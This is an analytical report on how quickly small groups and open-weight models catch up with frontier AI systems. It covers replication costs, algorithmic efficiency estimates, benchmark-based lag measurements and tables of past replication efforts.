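A later experiment suggests that the training changes little. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a Qwen3 base model, which solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems on the first attempt, with a version trained by reinforcement learning, which solved 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing only the first word to be "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%.

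Those tokens have a larger effect than the 4% suggests, because each one influences everything the base model writes afterwards, and the answers became almost twice as long. The mixture also requires running the trained model alongside the base model, but at 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, so the base model could still produce solutions that training had made rarer.

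Other researchers dispute the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. *ProRL*, from Nvidia, reports that much longer training uncovered strategies that the base model could not find even with extensive sampling. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a model that navigates mazes shown as images. The base model solved none of the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts, while the trained model solved some. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems that had been out of reach became solvable during training, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others.

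GRPO's formula helps explain why new abilities are hard to obtain. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, and these are the problems that most require a new way of reasoning. It proposes a curriculum of problems that lets the model build up to the hardest ones. More computing also helps up to a point, but NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* acknowledges that ProRL's gains faded after thousands of steps.

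A group with a few thousand GPU-hours is therefore likely to get most of its results from abilities the base model already has. It can add others by distilling a stronger model, if one exists. This is enough to catch up, as DeepCoder did on programming problems, but it gives the group no obvious way to overtake the developers of those models.

### Search systems around commercial models

Some small teams have briefly outscored the frontier developers on one test, ARC-AGI-2, without training any model. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps some of the puzzles private and measures how much each system costs to run per task.

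Such puzzles suit a search program because it can check a proposed rule against the example pairs. Poetiq, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, built a system that prompts a commercial model to write a short program for the rule. The system runs the program on the examples, gives the model any errors and prompts it for a better version. It repeats this several times and then chooses among the answers.

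| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google), first version | November 2025 | 45% | $77 |
| Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | early December 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 54.2% | $16 |
| Johan Land, using mainly GPT-5.2 | 3 February 2026 | 72.9% | $39 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated version | 12 February 2026 | 84.6% | $14 |

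Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own. Poetiq's search added 23 points, enough to beat Google's more expensive Deep Think. About a week later, OpenAI matched Poetiq's score at half the cost per task.

Johan Land, an individual developer, built a system that combined several ways of solving the puzzles and of choosing between the answers. GPT-5.2 alone had scored 53% for about $2 per task. Land's system scored 20 points higher but cost about 20 times as much, $39 per task, because it called the commercial models many more times. At that rate, the 120 tasks in the private test set cost about $4,700, which one person might pay but which is a high price for everyday use.

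Land's lead over the large developers lasted nine days. Google's updated Deep Think then scored almost 12 points higher at about a third of the cost. Deep Think also explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, so Google had combined a better model with its own search method. Land and Poetiq could rebuild their systems around a new model as soon as it went on sale, but Google could use its best model before anyone else had access to it.

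## How the cost of repeating a result falls with time

Land and Poetiq built on commercial models. A group that wants to train its own model to match a frontier system may not be able to afford it yet, but it can wait for the price to fall. It can estimate how long that will take from past prices.

Repeating a result gets cheaper with time because chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and better algorithms and data reduce the arithmetic needed. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that these two savings multiply, so halving both the price of arithmetic and the amount needed cuts the cost to a quarter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in chips at about 1.3-fold a year and in algorithms at about threefold. Together, these would cut the cost of any fixed result by a factor of about 3.9 each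 year.

Teams repeating a result can also use published code and avoid some of the original developer's failed experiments, though avoiding those experiments may save less than expected. Meta had OpenAI's paper to follow when it built OPT-175B, but Rethink Priorities estimates that Meta's total spending on computing was still 3.5 times the cost of the final training run, not far below the 4.1 times it estimates for OpenAI's GPT-3.

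### GPT-2, from $43,000 to $48

The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level is unusually well documented because Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, has done it repeatedly. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 units for a week in 2019, at $8 an hour each. That comes to about $43,000, close to the reported $50,000 cost of OpenGPT-2, a copy of the model.

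| Run | Date | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | 2019 | 32 TPU v3 units | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| llm.c | 2024 | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
| nanochat, first version | October 2025 | 8 H100s | 12 hours | $290 |
| nanochat | 29 January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| nanochat | 4 March 2026 | 8 H100s | 2.02 hours | $48 |

In 2024, Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672 using llm.c, his program for training GPT-2 models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. His later project, nanochat, covers every stage of building a small chatbot in about 8,000 lines of code. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that four hours of training, for about $100, produced a model that could hold a conversation, and that 12 hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2.

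Karpathy judged the llm.c model by its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but he judges nanochat by CORE, which combines 22 tests and on which GPT-2 scores 0.2565. The nanochat models also have a newer design, so they match GPT-2 without strictly replicating it. If matching GPT-2 counts as repeating the result, the cost fell about 900-fold in seven years, or 2.6-fold a year.

In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 in the saving up to 2024 to cheaper chips, 3 to needing less arithmetic, and the remaining factor of a little over 2 to software that uses the chips better. His factor for chips seems too high, because he takes an H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice its ordinary peak at the 16-bit precision usual for training. At the ordinary peak, the chips improved only about 5.4-fold per dollar.

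The rule of six operations per parameter per token shows where the rest of the saving came from. Karpathy believes that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. With 1.5 billion parameters, that takes 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 11% of what 32 TPU units could have done in a week at full speed. Karpathy's own run used about 30 billion tokens and so took 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 40% of what eight H100s can do in a day. The whole saving is then

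5.4 (chips) × 3.3 (less arithmetic) × 3.6 (better use of the chips) ≈ 64

which is $43,000 divided by $672. The token count for GPT-2 is uncertain, and Gundlach thinks it could be wrong by a factor of three. A lower count would shift some of the saving from the second factor to the third.

Karpathy needed fewer tokens partly because he trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content, and did not repeat the text many times as OpenAI had. Gundlach warns that FineWeb-Edu may be especially well suited to the HellaSwag test, so the saving might be smaller on other tests.

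A change of dataset also produced the largest recent time saving on the public leaderboard in *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025). Using 8-bit numbers and processing more text at each step shortened the training run from 3.04 to 2.76 hours in early February 2026. Switching to ClimbMix, an Nvidia dataset, then cut it to 2.02 hours.

That March, Karpathy had AI agents propose and test changes to the code for two days. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) says the agents found about 20 improvements, which shortened the run to 1.80 hours. One added a missing scaling factor to the model's attention mechanism.

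### The speed contest

Many of nanochat's improvements came from modded-nanogpt, a public contest that the programmer Keller Jordan started in 2024. Entrants use eight H100s to train a model with 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and are timed until the model's loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. According to *modded-nanogpt*, the organisers chose that figure to match Karpathy's copy of the small GPT-2.

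Karpathy's code, the baseline for the NanoGPT speedrun, took 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record was about 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed there until July. In May 2026, after dozens of failed experiments, three Yale students lowered it by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds, according to one of them (djdumpling, *modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026). At nanochat's price of $24 an hour for eight H100s, the cost of a run fell from $18 to 54 cents.

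METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records set up to March 2026 by the source of their ideas. Ideas that entrants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas they adapted from elsewhere made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented made it 1.6 times faster. One entrant gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention efficiently.

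The most important invention was Muon, an optimizer (the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes). Muon treats the changes to a layer as a whole and evens them out so that a few directions don't dominate. Chinese developers later used it to train two far larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Gundlach estimates that nearly all the time saved in the contest came from doing less arithmetic. Better use of the chips gave a speedup of only about 1.1-fold, probably because Karpathy's code was already efficient.

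The contest's 33-fold gain in two years makes progress look faster than it was, because entrants began with a design close to one from 2019 and could quickly add what researchers had published since. Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 and gets a rate of about 1.6-fold a year. Some of the tricks also work only on small models, as Jordan acknowledges.

The prices also leave out the cost of finding the improvements. Anyone can now download a script and match GPT-2 for $48, but nobody has added up what the 36 contributors to the speed contest spent on ideas that failed.

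### How long a fixed budget has to wait

Suppose that a result first costs *C* dollars and that its cost falls *g*-fold every year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*g*ᵗ. A group with a budget of *B* dollars can afford it when that equals *B*, so the wait is

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

For GPT-3, the final run cost about $12 million in 2020, and Meta's similar run cost about $1.7 million two years later. The cost fell by a factor of 7.1 in two years, so *g* is the square root of that, or about 2.7. A group with $100,000 would then wait

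ln(120) / ln(2.66) = 4.79 / 0.98 ≈ 4.9 years

or until about April 2025. Because the formula uses logarithms, extra money shortens the wait only slowly. Doubling the budget saves eight and a half months.

The wait depends heavily on Cottier's uncertain estimate for GPT-3. At $5 million, the bottom of his 90% range, the cost fell more slowly and the wait is 7.3 years. At $33 million, the top of the range, the higher starting price implies a much steeper fall and the wait is 3.9 years. Using the whole computing bills, $49 million and $6 million, gives a wait of 5.9 years.

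Meta's LLaMA-13B, released in February 2023, allows a rough check. Meta reported that it beat GPT-3 on most tests. Training its 13 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's total. That run would have cost about $540,000 on A100s, at the speed EleutherAI achieved and Google's price of $2.93 per GPU-hour. It would cost about $164,000 on H100s running at 40% of full speed, at $3 per GPU-hour.

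The formula gives about $820,000 for February 2023 and $100,000 for April 2025, both correct to within a factor of two. But a small group also has to carry out the run well. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 used about three-quarters as much compute as LLaMA-13B, which would cost about $126,000 under the same assumptions about H100s, but it scored nine points lower on MMLU.

### Faster estimates of progress

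Several researchers think that the computation needed for a given result has been falling much faster than the GPT-2 and GPT-3 prices suggest. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale. Within each of Meta's three LLaMA families, the models differ in size but share the same methods. Capability in these families rose by an average of 0.168 points each time training compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.72).

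Among leading models, better methods alone added 0.297 points a year. The same improvement through extra computation would have required

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

times as much of it, so methods improved about sixfold a year. The weak point is the figure of 0.168, which comes from only 12 models. The estimates and their error margins for the separate LLaMA families run from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

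For a team repeating an earlier result, the more relevant figure is how fast the training compute needed to reach an existing level of performance falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures this for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each level on an index of test scores, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author expects 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

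The fitted lines range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Some start from a model that used far more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one level, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, and methods had not improved that much in a week. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The author removed both and still found a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold a year, and the critic withdrew that objection.

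Other objections remain, because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. Reasoning models also do well partly by using more computation for each answer, which isn't counted as training compute. The critic still agreed that threefold a year was too low a rate for catching up.

Ho reviewed the evidence again in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and his best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He attributes much of the progress to better data. He also suggests that new methods save more in larger runs. In one set of experiments, the advantage of a modern transformer over an older kind of language model grew from 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this holds more widely, small groups gain less from new methods than rich developers, because they can only afford small runs. It would also help explain why the cost of reproducing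 GPT-2 has fallen so slowly.

### When the frontier's cost keeps rising

The formula so far gives the wait for one old result. If the cost of a frontier run grows *k*-fold every year, a result that appears *s* years later costs *C* × *k*ˢ, and the wait for it is

t = [ln(C/B) + s × ln(k)] / ln(g)

Each year of frontier progress therefore adds ln(*k*)/ln(*g*) years to the wait. To keep the wait constant, a group would have to multiply its budget by *k* every year.

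Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If chips deliver 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, spending has to grow about 3.8-fold a year, which is *k* in the table. The estimates from Ho and colleagues and from MIRI cover only the saving in computation, so for these *g* is that saving multiplied by 1.3 to account for cheaper chips. The waits are calculated from these assumptions and a constant budget of $100,000.

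| Basis for *g* | *g* | Wait for a $12 million result | Added wait per year of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, lowest (no saving) | 1.3 | 18.2 years | 5.1 years |
| GPT-3 to OPT-175B | 2.7 | 4.9 years | 1.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central (6-fold) | 7.8 | 2.3 years | 0.7 years |
| MIRI, median (16-fold) | 21 | 1.6 years | 0.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, highest (50-fold) | 65 | 1.1 years | 0.3 years |
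| MIRI, weighted average (60-fold) | 78 | 1.1 years | 0.3 years |

Based on the GPT-3 figures, a group that could match the 2020 frontier in 2025 would match the 2021 frontier in late 2027 and the 2022 frontier around the start of 2030. If costs fell faster, each wait would be shorter, but the group would still fall further behind as long as frontier spending grew and the group's budget did not.

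The larger values of *g* don't fit GPT-3's early years. If costs had fallen 7.8-fold a year, GPT-3 could have been replicated for $100,000 by autumn 2022, but even in early 2023, training LLaMA-13B would have cost several times that. MIRI's estimate covers later models and includes gains from post-training, so costs may since have begun to fall faster.

### Skipping the wait

All these waits assume that the group trains its own model from scratch. A group that downloads a base model can skip them, but it has to wait until a company chooses to release a good enough one. Repeating the pretraining behind the reasoning model s1 would cost about $7.4 million. With a budget of $100,000 and *g* at 2.7, its developers would have had to wait over four years for that price to fall far enough. Instead, they downloaded Alibaba's weights and spent about $21 on the final training run.

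Distillation can also save years of waiting. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. At a *g* of 2.7, costs would take about three and a half years to fall that far. MIRI deliberately counts such savings in its estimate because it expects developers to normally use existing models to train new ones.

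Distillation requires continued access to the stronger model's outputs, and the model's owner can cut off that access. For example, Anthropic reportedly blocked OpenAI's employees from using Claude. But a company can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

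## How long the lag is

A small group that downloads open weights starts at the level of the best open model, so its distance from the frontier depends on how far that model lags. Estimates of this lag from 2026 range from about three to ten months. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define the lag and which tests they choose.

### Three measures of distance

Let *F*(*t*) be the best score that any frontier system has reached by date *t*, and *O*(*t*) the best score that any follower has reached. There are three ways to express the distance between them:

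- The backward-looking lag is the age of the followers' present level. It is *t* minus the first date on which *F* was at least *O*(*t*).
- The forward-looking lag is the time the followers will need to reach today's frontier. It is the first date on which *O* is at least *F*(*t*), minus *t*.
- The score gap is *F*(*t*) − *O*(*t*).

Anyone can calculate the backward-looking lag and the score gap today, but the forward-looking lag can't be known until a follower reaches the frontier's current score. If both sides improve at the same steady pace, the two lags are equal. If the followers improve more slowly, the forward-looking lag is longer.

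The length of the lag also depends on what counts as catching up. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scored much higher than o1-preview on the AIME and MATH tests but about two points lower on GPQA Diamond. The lag was 130 days, or 4.3 months, if judged by mathematics alone.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put the same lag at 8.5 months. They averaged scores on several reasoning tests, on which R1 started 12.1 points behind, and measured from the release of o1-preview to May 2025, when an updated R1 closed that gap. Measuring from the release of the full o1 in December 2024 would give less than six months.

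The date of a single model can be ambiguous. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Those dates are almost four months apart, which is as long as some estimates of the whole lag.

### Epoch AI's studies of open weights

The most careful measurements use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 Epoch AI used it to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. The procedure has five steps:

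1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, find the open model with the highest index score so far.
2. Draw a random sample from all the benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and recalculate every model's score. Doing this many times shows how much the scores depend on the particular results available.
3. Compare the open model with each earlier frontier model in all of these samples. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of them, it counts as having caught up.
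4. Find the most recent date on which the frontier model was one that the open model had caught up with. The time since then is the lag for that day.
5. Average the lags for all the days.

The average lag was four months. The 5% rule favors the open models, because an open model that scores lower than an earlier leader in 94% of the samples still counts as its equal. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average rose to six months.

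The score gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the frontier's score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points correspond to almost seven months of progress. This estimate is closer to the result of the stricter rule.

Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how much the tolerance can matter. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) but 1.9 points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025). Under the strict rule, its lag on release day was the 153 days, or five months, since Gemini 3 Pro came out.

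Under the tolerant rule, a shortfall of 1.9 points may be small enough to ignore. The count would then start with the first significantly better model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 and came out on 11 December 2025. That would make the lag 4.3 months. If Kimi K2.6 also counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, the count starts on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a score of 155.3, and the lag is 2.4 months.

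A score gap and a lag can move differently. On its release day, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points while the strict lag grew by three days.

An earlier Epoch AI study, from October 2025, found an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score level that open models had reached, it measured how much earlier a closed model had reached it, rather than measuring the lag day by day. It ignored differences that were not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, counted as matching GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

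The gap varied widely in those years. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The measured lag rose from three months to four, but the method also changed, so the rise is weak evidence that open models have since fallen further behind.

Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased.

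### How the answer changes with the test

A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds about five percentage points apart and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one.

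Part of that difference may come from the testing. To keep private questions away from a model's developer, testers often run open models through an outside hosting company, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. Some closed developers have also had access to material from supposedly private tests. Both problems would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. Still, training on problems that resemble a public benchmark can easily raise a model's score on that benchmark without improving its other work as much.

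Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) measured skills useful for hacking and computer defence. The best open model was GLM-5.3 from Zhipu (now Z.ai). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put its predecessor, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind closed models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks, but only as well as one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models.

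Similar lags appear on tasks unrelated to hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and open models were about seven months behind on it in September 2026.

Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues think it halves with each generation of models. They divide the history of language models into periods and use new tests for each one. They scale the scores on each test so that the period's best is 100, then average the results. They measure how long open models took to match the period's first important closed model.

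An updated R1 took 8.5 months to do this for reasoning models, which implies a lag of about 17 months in the period before if the lag halved. For agent models, such as those that carry out long programming jobs, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to overtake Claude Opus 4.5. But Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and that an open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Measured against GPT-5.2, the lag fell by about 30% from the previous period. By contrast, the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest when R1 appeared in January 2025 and has grown since.

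Extrapolating the trend from a single index can be misleading. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, did not take this forecast literally. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate measures, the average lag stayed almost constant at just under five months.

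Open-weight models still trailed the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65. A model can be only three months behind by date and still score much lower if the frontier has just jumped. The Tom's Hardware article also cites an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind if they lose access to chips and to the outputs of American models.

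### What fits on one graphics card

The largest open models need several data-centre chips to run, so in August 2025 Epoch AI looked only at models that fit on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500.

The card has about 29.8 gibibytes of memory. Epoch AI assumed that the text in use takes 6.6 gibibytes and the software takes 2, which leaves about 21 for the weights. Compressed to roughly four bits, each weight takes 0.54 bytes, so the card can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models write much longer answers, and the text for a 20,000-token answer would need about 15 gibibytes. By the same calculation, the card could then hold only about 25 billion parameters.

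Epoch AI found that the best open models with up to 40 billion parameters matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It fitted one line to the scores of these models and another to those of frontier models, then averaged the distance between the two lines.

| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 7.3 months |
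| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people vote between two answers) | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest on LM Arena, the only measure based on people's preferences, which suggests that small models do better on tests than in everyday use. Epoch AI similarly warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. However, small models were gaining 125 rating points a year on LM Arena, compared with 80 for frontier models.

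### Lags of small groups

Nearly all of these lags measure how long well-funded companies took to catch up. Moonshot used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of K2.6. That is 12 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet. Meta used more compute to catch up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Anthropic used to train it. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B and 2.7 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

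The table gives the lags for small groups and for borderline cases such as BLOOM and Stable Diffusion. Most of these lags start from the original's announcement, so the true lags are somewhat longer.

| Frontier result | Date | Match | Date | Lag in months | Kind of match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | March 2016 | Leela Zero | by May 2018 | 26 | Stronger than humans; no direct games |
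| AlphaZero in chess | December 2017 | Leela Chess Zero | May 2019 | 17 | Similar strength, judged by results against Stockfish |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | August 2019 | 6 | Most text-prediction tests |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | BLOOM | July 2022 | 26 | Similar overall, on a state computer |
| AlphaFold 2 | mid-2020 | OpenFold | November 2022 | about 28 | Strict replication, partly by distillation |
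| CLIP | January 2021 | LAION's large CLIP | about October 2022 | 21 | Strict replication, on a public supercomputer |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 6 | One measure of image quality |
| GPT-4 passes the level of Llama 2 70B | by March 2023 | Covenant-72B | March 2026 | at least 36 | Four multiple-choice tests |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | Boltz-1 | November 2024 | 6 | Most structures, but weaker on antibodies |
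| o1-preview | September 2024 | s1 | January 2025 | 5 | One mathematics test, with Alibaba's weights |
| o3-mini, lowest setting | January 2025 | DeepCoder-14B | April 2025 | 2 | One programming test, with DeepSeek's weights |

Covenant-72B needs a separate calculation because it matched Llama 2 70B, which was not a frontier model. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 2 70B scores 113 and the first version of GPT-4 scores 126. The frontier had therefore passed Llama 2's level by March 2023 at the latest, three years before Covenant-72B.

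Five of the eleven lags are six months or less. Those for Stable Diffusion 1.5, s1 and DeepCoder are each based on a single test, and Boltz-1 still had a weakness that its developers' own comparison did not reveal. The evidence for OpenGPT-2 was broader, but GPT-2 was by far the cheapest of the language models to copy. The other six lags range from 17 months to at least three years.

Small or publicly funded groups that trained language models from scratch took longer with each generation, from 6 months for GPT-2 to 26 for GPT-3 and at least 36 for a model that fell short of GPT-4. For companies, the lag shrank from 23 months for Meta's OPT-175B (after GPT-3) to 14 for DeepSeek-V2 (after GPT-4) and 8.5 for DeepSeek's updated R1 (after o1-preview). Each trend rests on only three cases, which involve different tests, but the waiting-time formula predicts a growing lag for a group whose budget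 does not grow as fast as the frontier's.

s1 and DeepCoder avoided such long waits because they started from weights that others had trained. Two models from the summer of 2023 show the same advantage on Epoch AI's index. MosaicML trained MPT-30B from scratch with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and it scores 100, 26 points below GPT-4. A month later Stability AI released Stable Beluga 2, a further-trained version of Meta's Llama 2, which scores 116. Part of the difference is due to size, since Llama 2 has more than twice as many parameters as MPT-30B.

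Measuring lag from the date the frontier first passed a model's score can make a weak match look better than it is. The model s1 scored 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 54% in June 2024 and o1-preview scored 73.3% that September, so the frontier first passed s1's score with o1-preview. This gives s1 a lag of less than five months on this test too, although it scored almost 14 points below o1-preview.

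### Nonprofits and universities with larger budgets

A few public and charitable organisations train much larger language models from scratch than volunteers can. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, develops the Olmo models. A Swiss public consortium developed Apertus, and Marin trains its models on donated computing time.

Such models are hard to place on the same scale as the frontier. Epoch AI scores only models with enough benchmark results, and its October 2025 data lists the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 13B without an index score. Training compute is a rough substitute. OLMo 2 13B, released at the end of 2024, used an estimated 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about one and a half times as much as GPT-3 and one forty-sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Better methods and data will have made each operation more effective than in 2020, so OLMo 2 13B's lag in performance is shorter than these figures suggest.

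Moonshot's models are a better comparison for Marin. Marin's run needs about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Moonshot used 3.0 × 10²⁴ for its first Kimi K2, which scored 140.6 on the index in July 2025. The frontier had passed that score in December 2024 with o1. If Marin's finished model matched Kimi K2 and came out in early 2027, it would be a little over two years behind the frontier.

Marin could do better by using newer methods. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December 2025 with 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight months after the frontier reached that level in April. But both Chinese companies could afford extensive post-training, which raised their models' scores. A nonprofit that spent everything on pretraining would not get the same result from the same compute.

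### Attempts without an end date

A table of matches leaves out failures such as Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2, EleutherAI's attempt to replicate GPT-3, and DALL-E mini.

The median of the eleven lags in the table is 17 months. Including the three failed attempts raises it to almost two years, assuming each would have taken longer than the middle case. An average can't include these attempts, because their lags have no end. The true median is probably higher still, because few people write about a model that disappointed its developers.

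Epoch AI's October 2025 average has a milder form of the same problem. It covers only the score levels that open models had already reached, so it leaves out the newest frontier levels, which might take longest to match. The 2026 day-by-day method avoids this because each day without a better open model adds a day to the lag.

Exaggerated claims also make the lag look shorter than it is. Vicuna was reported to have come close to ChatGPT within four months, and Open-RS was reported to have passed o1-preview on the AIME, but neither result held up.

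Other results have not yet been matched. AlphaFold 3 still outperforms the academic programs on antibodies. When Covenant-72B appeared, three years after GPT-4's release, no model pretrained on computers linked over the internet had matched GPT-4.

The gap between release dates usually understates the leader's head start. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. DeepSeek-V2's lag is 14 months counted from GPT-4's release, but about 21 months counted from the end of its training. Followers also need time between training and release, so a fair comparison would subtract DeepSeek's own delay, but companies rarely publish both dates.

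## What the groups depended on

Some groups caught up in months and others took years, partly because they started with very different resources. The table covers the eleven matches used to measure the lags, plus EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, which fell well short of GPT-3.

| Project | Method | Computing | Data | Others' weights | Others' outputs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGPT-2 | OpenAI's paper | $50,000 of cloud time | Web pages | None | None | Two recent graduates |
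| Leela Zero | DeepMind's paper | About 500 volunteers | Self-play | Facebook's, at times | Games by Facebook's network | A champion chess programmer |
| Leela Chess Zero | DeepMind's paper, with gaps | Volunteers | Self-play | None | None | A Stockfish programmer |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (fell short) | OpenAI's paper and settings | CoreWeave | The Pile | None | None | Engineers and hobbyists |
| BLOOM | Published papers and code | French state, $3.4 million | Text in 46 languages | None | None | Dozens of designers, about three engineers |
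| OpenFold | DeepMind's full paper | Research institutes, Nvidia, Stability AI | Public protein structures | AlphaFold 2's | Most training examples | Academic specialists |
| LAION's CLIP | OpenAI's paper | German public supercomputer | Web pictures and captions | OpenAI's CLIP, as a filter | CLIP's scores | Volunteers and researchers |
| Stable Diffusion | The group's own | Stability AI | LAION's collection | OpenAI's text encoder | CLIP's scores | The method's inventors |
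| Covenant-72B | Built on DiLoCo | Participants, for rewards | Public text | None | None known | A start-up |
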